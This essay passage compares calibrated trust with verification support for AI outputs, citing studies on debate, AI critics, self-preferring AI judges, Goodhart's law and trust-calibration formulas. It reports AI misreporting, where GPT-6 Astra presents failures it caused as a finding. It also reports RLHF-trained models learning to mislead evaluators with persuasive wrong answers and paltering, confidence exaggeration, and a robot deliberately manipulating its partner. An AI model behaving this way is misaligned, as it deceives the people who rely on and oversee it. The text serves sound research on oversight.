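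Two more recent experiments tested claims that are harder to settle with a quotation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and judges with mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for specialist knowledge. The questions were intended to be ones the judges couldn't already answer.

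| Experiment | Accuracy used for comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | 74% with a single adviser | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% with no help | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% before the debate | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 41.3% before the debate | 57.6% |

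Debate helped in all four experiments. The experiments made different comparisons, so their gains don't show which design is best, but accuracy was clearly highest where a genuine quotation could settle the question. After hearing both sides, judges still got about three in ten answers wrong in one of the two recent experiments and about four in ten wrong in the other.

The 2026 result is also rather uncertain. Its percentages would fit 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92, so the experiment was probably small. The benefit reportedly carried over to related topics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and is no evidence of an effect. Debate didn't reliably help AI judges either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models started out much more accurate than the human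 judges, so they had less room to improve and more right answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could change.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views became less accurate after hearing a single adviser, falling from 63.4% to 55.9%. After a debate between two systems, the same group improved from 64.2% to 71.1%. The adviser also raised these judges' confidence in answers that stayed wrong by more than debate did. However, the comparison may be unfair to ordinary assistants. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Michael and colleagues told their single adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Most assistants are wrong far less often. The same paper notes that in experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more with stronger advisers of this kind and so became less accurate. A capable adviser that defends whatever answer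 it is given is therefore a bad substitute for checking, but debate could beat it without beating a good assistant that chooses its own answer.

A judge who relies on a debate assumes that one debater will find the truth and argue for it. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same clause in a contract. Software can confirm that every quotation is genuine, but the judge won't learn about a clause that neither side quotes.

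### AI systems that check other AI systems

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another system's output. A good criticism can help users check answers they couldn't check alone. For example, a user who could never have found a bug may be able to confirm it once the critic points to the line. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a critic that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic can help a weaker AI acting as a judge in areas where answers can be verified.

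These results concern tasks with a definite right answer. The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Models that fall short of a standard may also be poor at noticing when another model's work does.

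An earlier round of these tests shows the kind of error that a reviewer would need to catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models under test so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report could be badly misleading even if all its calculations were right. A proof checker would not catch this problem, because noticing it requires asking why so many runs returned no answer.

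An AI reviewer may also favour its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this preference and can increase it. Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but a model with a different name may not be independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research in which AI judges favoured models from their own family, or models that work in similar ways.

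Some of this apparent favouritism may be due to inability. A model that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one, and it might choose a similar model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average, but on multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still showed a clear preference for their own answers.

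The remedy for an undetected error depends on its cause. If an AI judge misses the error because it favours its own work, a reviewer from an unrelated model family may catch it. If the judge can't recognise the right answer, an unrelated reviewer of the same ability may do no better, and the user needs a more capable reviewer or an output that is easier to check.

### Is it reasonable to rely on what one can't check?

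The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), long before anyone asked a chatbot for advice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert has good reasons to believe a claim, after an inquiry that a layperson hasn't made and perhaps couldn't make.
2. The layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons.
3. The layperson therefore has good reasons to believe the claim, without having the evidence for it.

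Hardwig thought that deferring to experts was often the most rational course, because people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also have to rely on each other. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. No single person could have done the experiment, so if anyone knows its result, they know it partly by trusting others.

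One objection is that the layperson can't really assess the expert. They can ask other experts, but Hardwig accepted that this only lengthens the chain of people they have to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a more practical answer in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what qualified assessors think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right. He also pointed out that agreement adds little if the second expert merely follows the first.

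Hardwig's argument could apply to AI, but its second step needs more support. A surgeon can lose their licence, and their colleagues know when operations go badly. A chatbot's fluent answer comes with neither protection, and the user may be using a version released last week, so they need a different reason to think the answer is well founded. A Lean certificate is an excellent reason for the theorem it covers. A long track record can also be a good reason. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. People at Epoch could see whether a chart was acceptable, which gave them grounds to rely on charts they hadn't yet seen.

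With these substitutes, users still have to trust a proof checker, a second model, a track record or an institution such as an auditor, instead of the answer itself. This is often a large improvement, since many people can inspect a single proof checker and use it for thousands of theorems. But users can trust a checker too much or too little, just as they can an AI's answer, so calibration still matters.

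Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a second AI approves 90% of its right answers and catches 80% of its wrong ones. The chance that an approved answer is right is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.02), or about 98%. If the second AI shares many of the first one's blind spots and catches only 30% of the errors, the chance falls to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.07), or about 92%. A user who assumes the higher catch rate will expect about 2 wrong answers in every 100 approved ones and get about 8. The user can't discover this from the answers, so someone else has to measure what share of errors the second AI catches, using cases with known answers, and tell the user the result.

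## Does aiming at verification avoid the problems of aiming at trust?

Goodhart's law applies to measures of verification as much as to measures of trust. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Once someone publishes the share of errors that a checking system catches, the system's developer has a reason to raise that number, whether or not users end up accepting fewer wrong answers.

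### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. It distinguishes the goal (G), what someone wants, from the metric (M), what they measure.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus some noise, so picking the highest M also selects for good luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a company might test 50 versions of an interface and keep the one whose users catch the most errors. If luck and real quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably still better than average, but only by about 5 points. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme noise is much more common than extreme quality, higher scores at the top can go with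 worse results.

In the extremal variant, the relationship holds over the usual range but fails outside it. For example, a second citation may help a reader check an answer, but a fortieth may make the useful one harder to find. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), too few citations make claims hard to verify, and too many can make decisions less accurate.

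In the causal variant, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers doesn't necessarily write more informative ones.

In the adversarial variant, an agent with different aims exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. With AI, the agent could be a company that wants sales or a model whose training rewards a high score.

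### Matching trust to reliability

Let T be a user's trust in a system and R its reliability, both between 0 and 1. A designer who wants calibrated trust can try to minimise

(T − R)²

This reaches zero when trust equals reliability, but a system can get there without making anyone better at spotting errors.

For example, an AI might be right 80% of the time while a user whose trust is 0.6 accepts 60% of its outputs at random. If a warmer tone raises the user's trust to 0.8, the user accepts 80% at random, and the penalty falls from 0.04 to zero. The user then judges 68% of outputs correctly instead of 56%, but also accepts 80% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. Sensitivity (d′) is zero before and after.

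Averages can also hide a mismatch between trust and accuracy. If an AI reports equal numbers of study locations and main findings, and is right about 95% of the locations and 65% of the findings, a user whose trust is 0.8 for every answer gets a perfect score overall. But that user trusts the findings too much and the locations too little.

The formula also doesn't specify which number should change. If trust is 0.7 and reliability is 0.9, the system could close the gap by getting another 200 of every 1,000 answers wrong. No designer would want this, but it scores as well as giving the user a good reason to trust the system more.

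A system cannot observe T or R, so it has to estimate both. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that tracks the gap between the two estimates and responds when the gap passes a threshold. About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate comes from whether the user accepts or rejects the system's outputs, and the rest comes from ratings. The estimate is therefore much the same for a user who accepts an answer after checking it carefully and one who accepts it unread. The reliability estimate starts from a general benchmark and changes when a human observer records good or bad signs.

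After 144 logged steps, Ding and colleagues concluded that the system should act on the underlying evidence instead of the gap between two numbers. They also found that, under its policy, the system responded to over-trust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap in all six observed cases. Six cases are weak evidence, but the conclusion is notable because Ding and colleagues were trying to make trust calibration work.

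### Scoring decisions instead

A verification objective can score the user's decisions and subtract a price for the time they take:

V = R × H + (1 − R) × (1 − F) − λt

As before, H is the share of right outputs the user accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs the user accepts. The variable t is the time per output in minutes, and λ is the number of correct decisions a minute is worth.

With the same 80% accurate AI, a user who accepts 80% of outputs at random and spends no time checking scores 0.68. Suppose source passages raise H to 90% and lower F to 20%, but take a minute to read. The user then judges 88% of outputs correctly. If each minute lowers the score by 0.05, the user scores 0.83, which is better than the 0.80 from accepting everything unread. If each minute lowers it by 0.10, the user scores 0.78 and would do better to accept everything without reading the passages.

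This removes two of the failures. Too much trust in the findings and too little in the locations no longer cancel out, because each decision counts separately. A system also can't raise its score by becoming less reliable. If the user accepts 70% of outputs at random, a drop in reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.58.

The warmer tone is harder to rule out. It raised the user's share of correct decisions from 56% to 68%, so it also improves V. If an AI is right 95% of the time, persuading everyone to accept every output gives a score of 0.95, even though nobody has checked anything. To reward only the ability to tell right from wrong, a designer could use a balanced score, (H + 1 − F)/2, which gives 0.5 to anyone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. This score doesn't account for how rare errors are or how long checks take, so the designer still needs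 V to decide whether checking is worthwhile.

Rewarding a system for good decisions doesn't prevent it from manipulating the user either. The simulated robot that failed with the bottles on purpose, so that its partner would stop it from dropping the glass, was maximising the team's reward and had no trust target. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found similar manipulation in a simulated search for threats in a town, where a robot advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. When the researchers assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot says, the robot sometimes gave the opposite of its real advice. They fixed this by adding a reward for gaining trust to the robot's reward for good decisions, with little loss in the team's performance.

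### Measures that are easier to collect

Designers can score decisions only if they know which outputs are right. They can much more easily count citations and clicks on sources, measure time on the page, or ask users whether they feel they have checked. A system can raise all of these measures without helping anyone find an error. It can split one source into four links, write a vague answer that takes longer to understand, or display a message that it has consulted twelve documents.

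Citation counts show how this could happen. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses more than 12,000 votes by people who compared answers from AI systems that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a subset of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. People's preference for an answer was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as with supporting ones (0.29). These are correlations, but a developer who trained a model on such votes would have little reason to make sure the model's citations were relevant.

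Experts with access to the sources had different preferences. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. Holding other features constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose citations were more evenly spread over different sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These findings may be partly compatible with those of *Search Arena*, which seems to count cited sources, whereas Hou and colleagues separate the number of sources from repeated citations of the same one. But variety is no safer as a target. Hou and colleagues found that AI judges, which couldn't open the sources, favoured variety by 5 to 8 points, so a model trained on their verdicts could gain by adding unrelated sources.

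A system can also mislead people with examples that are all genuine. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If a person guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12, the new example can't expose the mistake because it fits both the guess and the real rule.

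Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if an AI draws examples from the user's own hypothesis, and the user treats them as independent evidence, a group of perfectly rational users gets no closer to the truth on average, even though each user becomes more confident. In their experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random examples of a rule found it, compared with 8.4% of those who saw examples chosen to fit their guess and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have inflated its figure. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable, so a question such as "do you feel you have checked this?" would have favoured the wrong design.

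Even the catch rate can mislead if a system adds obvious errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain subtle errors, and a user accepts every right output and catches 4 of the errors. The system then replaces 80 right outputs with obvious nonsense, all of which the user rejects. The catch rate rises from 20% to 84%, and the balanced score rises from 0.60 to 0.92. The same 16 subtle errors get through, and the user has 80 more answers to replace. The number of correct decisions stays at 984, so V also stays the same unless rejecting the nonsense takes extra time. A designer can prevent this by also scoring the final work, after the user has replaced the rejected answers.

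### Training on approval

The best-known experiment on this risk is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic scorer that imitates their ratings.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each of two tasks and paid people more for correct judgements. In the first task, the questions were about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long (tokens are units of text slightly shorter than a word). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

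The researchers trained small models with three rewards. For the story task, they used two scorers, one based on earlier judgements of such arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
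|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

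The trained models had become better at passing the checks people made. They selected or invented quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, which the models had never seen. This is a serious problem for verification support, because the evaluators already had the source or could run the program.

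A later re-analysis casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

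Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as training went on, the opposite of the original pattern. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the experiments with people or rerun the other two settings. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed products that learned from user feedback.

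The original figures are therefore better evidence about training with a scorer that can't tell right from wrong, and a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Such a scorer rewards persuasion, and people may then miss persuasive wrong answers even when they have the source. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people much less often when wrong, which supports this reading.

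*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measures: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, the increases were between 4% and 10%. Paltering is a particular problem for verification support because every statement can pass a check against its source.

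### Measures that are harder to game

Seeded errors measure whether people catch mistakes rather than whether they appear to be checking, but the planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and finds 18 real ones. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 20 and the reviewer missed 2. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real errors, there were about 45 and the reviewer missed 27. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automatic detector. It was almost perfect at finding faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than chance on the models trained for approval.

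It would be better to plant real errors that earlier reviewers missed than invented ones, and the system's developer shouldn't choose them. Small tests are also imprecise, so a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The result may not carry over to other users, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. The result also may not last. In the word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller found that people who saw recommendations lowered their criterion between the first ten trials and the next ten, so a tester should repeat the test and report the criterion along with sensitivity.

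Keeping the right answers hidden from the system stops it from memorising them or adjusting its output to a known test. But the programs that passed unseen tests show that a model can learn what people usually check without seeing any particular check. Hidden answers can also leak slowly, because a developer who tries many versions and keeps the best scorer is fitting the product to the test. And producing the answers is expensive in the fields where users most need help.

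Delayed outcomes are harder to fake. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer finding that a television lacked the resolution they needed. Language models played the customers and judges during training, and the researchers then tested both versions with 200 people.

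| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer who looked only at the first row would see no difference. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be fully accurate to help, because the assistant can't improve it with a more flattering sales pitch. Still, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so the study couldn't show whether they had rejected a product that would have suited them. The parole board has the same difficulty with prisoners it doesn't release. Outside a simulation, outcomes can also take years to arrive and may depend largely on luck.

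Independent evidence protects users from a system that selects the evidence for its own answers. In the house-price experiment, the model that made the mistake also produced the evidence that misled everyone. In Batista and Griffiths' study, only 14.1% of people found the rule when an AI chose examples to contradict their guesses, and random examples were more useful. But it can be hard to establish that sources are independent, since five websites may have copied the same error, and an independent source isn't necessarily competent.

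Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that using metrics always causes some distortion. Using several measures that fail in different ways at least makes them harder to game. An assistant that scores well on tests with planted errors but leaves customers with regrets should prompt an investigation.

### The reply from calibrated trust

Advocates of calibrated trust can argue that the (T − R)² formula oversimplifies their view. Lee and See already wanted trust to vary between a system's functions and from moment to moment. The formula becomes much more demanding when applied to each output separately.

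Suppose the penalty for each output is the squared difference between the user's trust and 1 if the output is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A user who gives every output from an 80% accurate AI a trust of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Now suppose the source passages let the user sort 1,000 outputs into 750 that are right 96% of the time and 250 that are right 32% of the time. If the user's trust matches those rates, the average penalty falls to about 0.08. Trust is calibrated in both cases, but in the second the user can also tell which outputs are more likely to be right. A warm tone could not provide that information, and the penalty reaches zero only when the user knows which outputs are right.

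For individual outputs, the two aims require the same ability. But the designer has to measure different things, because trust in each output is a belief that the user has to report, while a decision can be observed. In a parole case or a medical consultation, though, a probability can be more useful than a yes or no, and item-by-item calibration rewards users for getting that probability right.

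Users also need to judge overall reliability to decide what to check, and overestimating it can do more harm than underestimating it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates people who judge online information one after another, with help from an AI credibility label. When people trusted a weak AI too much, the group did worse than it would have with no AI. When they trusted a strong AI too little, they only lost the benefit of its information. The squared formula would penalize both mistakes equally if the gaps were the same size.

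The view of reliability shouldn't come only from the system's own stated confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an AI rewarded for both accurate confidence reports and approval to act alone will exaggerate its confidence on some tasks. Let p be the true chance of success and r the reported one. In a simple case where the chance of approval equals r and success is worth 1, the reward is

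−w_C(r − p)² + w_A r

If w_C is the weight on honest reporting, w_A is the weight on approval, and p is the AI's chance of being right, the best report is r = p + w_A/(2w_C). With weights of 1 and 0.2, an AI that is right 70% of the time does best by reporting 80%. If people approve anything above a fixed threshold, the AI does best by exaggerating on tasks below that threshold where the gain from approval outweighs the penalty. Small exaggerations are hard to detect, because halving the size of one roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to notice it. Lovén and colleagues identify separating roles as one solution, which suggests that users should get accuracy figures from someone who gains nothing when users accept an answer.

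### Well-placed trust and the objection to steering

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place trust well, by trusting those who are trustworthy and withholding trust from those who aren't. She rejects the idea that more trust is a good aim in itself. Placing trust well requires evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant respect. In a 2013 talk, she said she might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

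On this view, the user whose trust rose from 0.6 to 0.8 because of a warmer tone hasn't placed trust well, even though 0.8 is the correct level. The tone isn't evidence of accuracy, because an AI that was right half the time could have used it just as effectively. A tested record on similar questions or a source passage would be evidence.

O'Neill's arguments only partly support verification, however. She points out that trust matters precisely where people lack proof, since someone with a guarantee doesn't need to trust. She also criticises accountability systems that judge professionals by indicators chosen because they are easy to measure, since this can distract professionals from their real work. A company that required staff to click three sources per answer would be open to the same criticism.

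The objection from autonomy is about how a system changes someone's mind. A system that tries to adjust users' trust can leave them with an accurate belief without giving them a good reason to hold it. The robot that failed on purpose did this, so its partner would not be able to tell whether to stay wary later with a different robot or table. The method would also probably stop working if the robot explained it, whereas a source passage works just as well when the user knows why it is there.

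Defenders of trust-aware design can answer that every interface influences belief, including one that selects three passages and orders them. This is true, so the objection can't be to all influence. It applies best to influence that would work equally well whether or not the AI deserved the trust. Telling users that an AI gets 35% of main findings wrong also lowers their trust, but with a relevant fact they can question. People can also agree to be steered. A pilot who signs up for training with simulated failures knows that some alarms will be false, though not which ones. The objection therefore counts against hidden steering, but much less against calibrating trust with honest information.

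### Using the two aims together

Users who have an accurate view of an AI's reliability can better choose which outputs to check, and verification support helps them judge whether those outputs are correct. Suppose an AI fills in a table with 500 study locations, 2% of them wrong, and 500 main findings, 20% of them wrong. A researcher has time to check 500 of the 1,000 cells.

| | A check catches 40% of errors | A check catches 80% of errors |
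|---|---|---|
| The researcher picks cells at random | 22 errors caught | 44 errors caught |
| The researcher knows to check the findings | 40 errors caught | 80 errors caught |

In this invented example, either improvement alone roughly doubles the number of errors caught, and the two together nearly quadruple it.

A designer could combine the aims by having an outside tester measure accuracy for each type of task, showing users those figures beside the sources, and judging the product by users' decisions and later outcomes. Trust ratings would still help diagnose problems. If users rate their trust in the findings at 0.95 when only 80% are right, the designer knows the users have misunderstood something. The ratings are more likely to stay informative if nobody is rewarded for changing them.

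Moving from a trust target to a verification objective changes the possible failures as follows.

| Failure | What happens to it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is right on average but wrong for each type of task | Vanishes | Scoring each decision separately |
| The system gets worse to match low trust | Vanishes | Rewarding correct decisions, since a balanced score alone can still improve |
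| A pleasant tone makes people accept more | Moves | It still raises the number of correct decisions if the AI is usually right, but not the balanced score |
| The system misleads users for their own good | Moves | A reward for good decisions can still favour it, so designers need a separate rule against it |
| The system exaggerates its reliability | Moves | It may choose flattering evidence instead, unless the evidence comes from elsewhere |
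| Errors become more persuasive | Moves | The risk is greatest when training rewards approval from someone who can't tell right from wrong |
| Citations, clicks and checking time grow without helping | Newly appears | Using easy measures in place of correct decisions |
| Crude errors improve the catch rate while subtle ones pass | Newly appears | Failing to score the final work or to test with realistic errors |
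| Users spend more time checking than the errors are worth | Newly appears | Leaving out the price of time or setting it too low |
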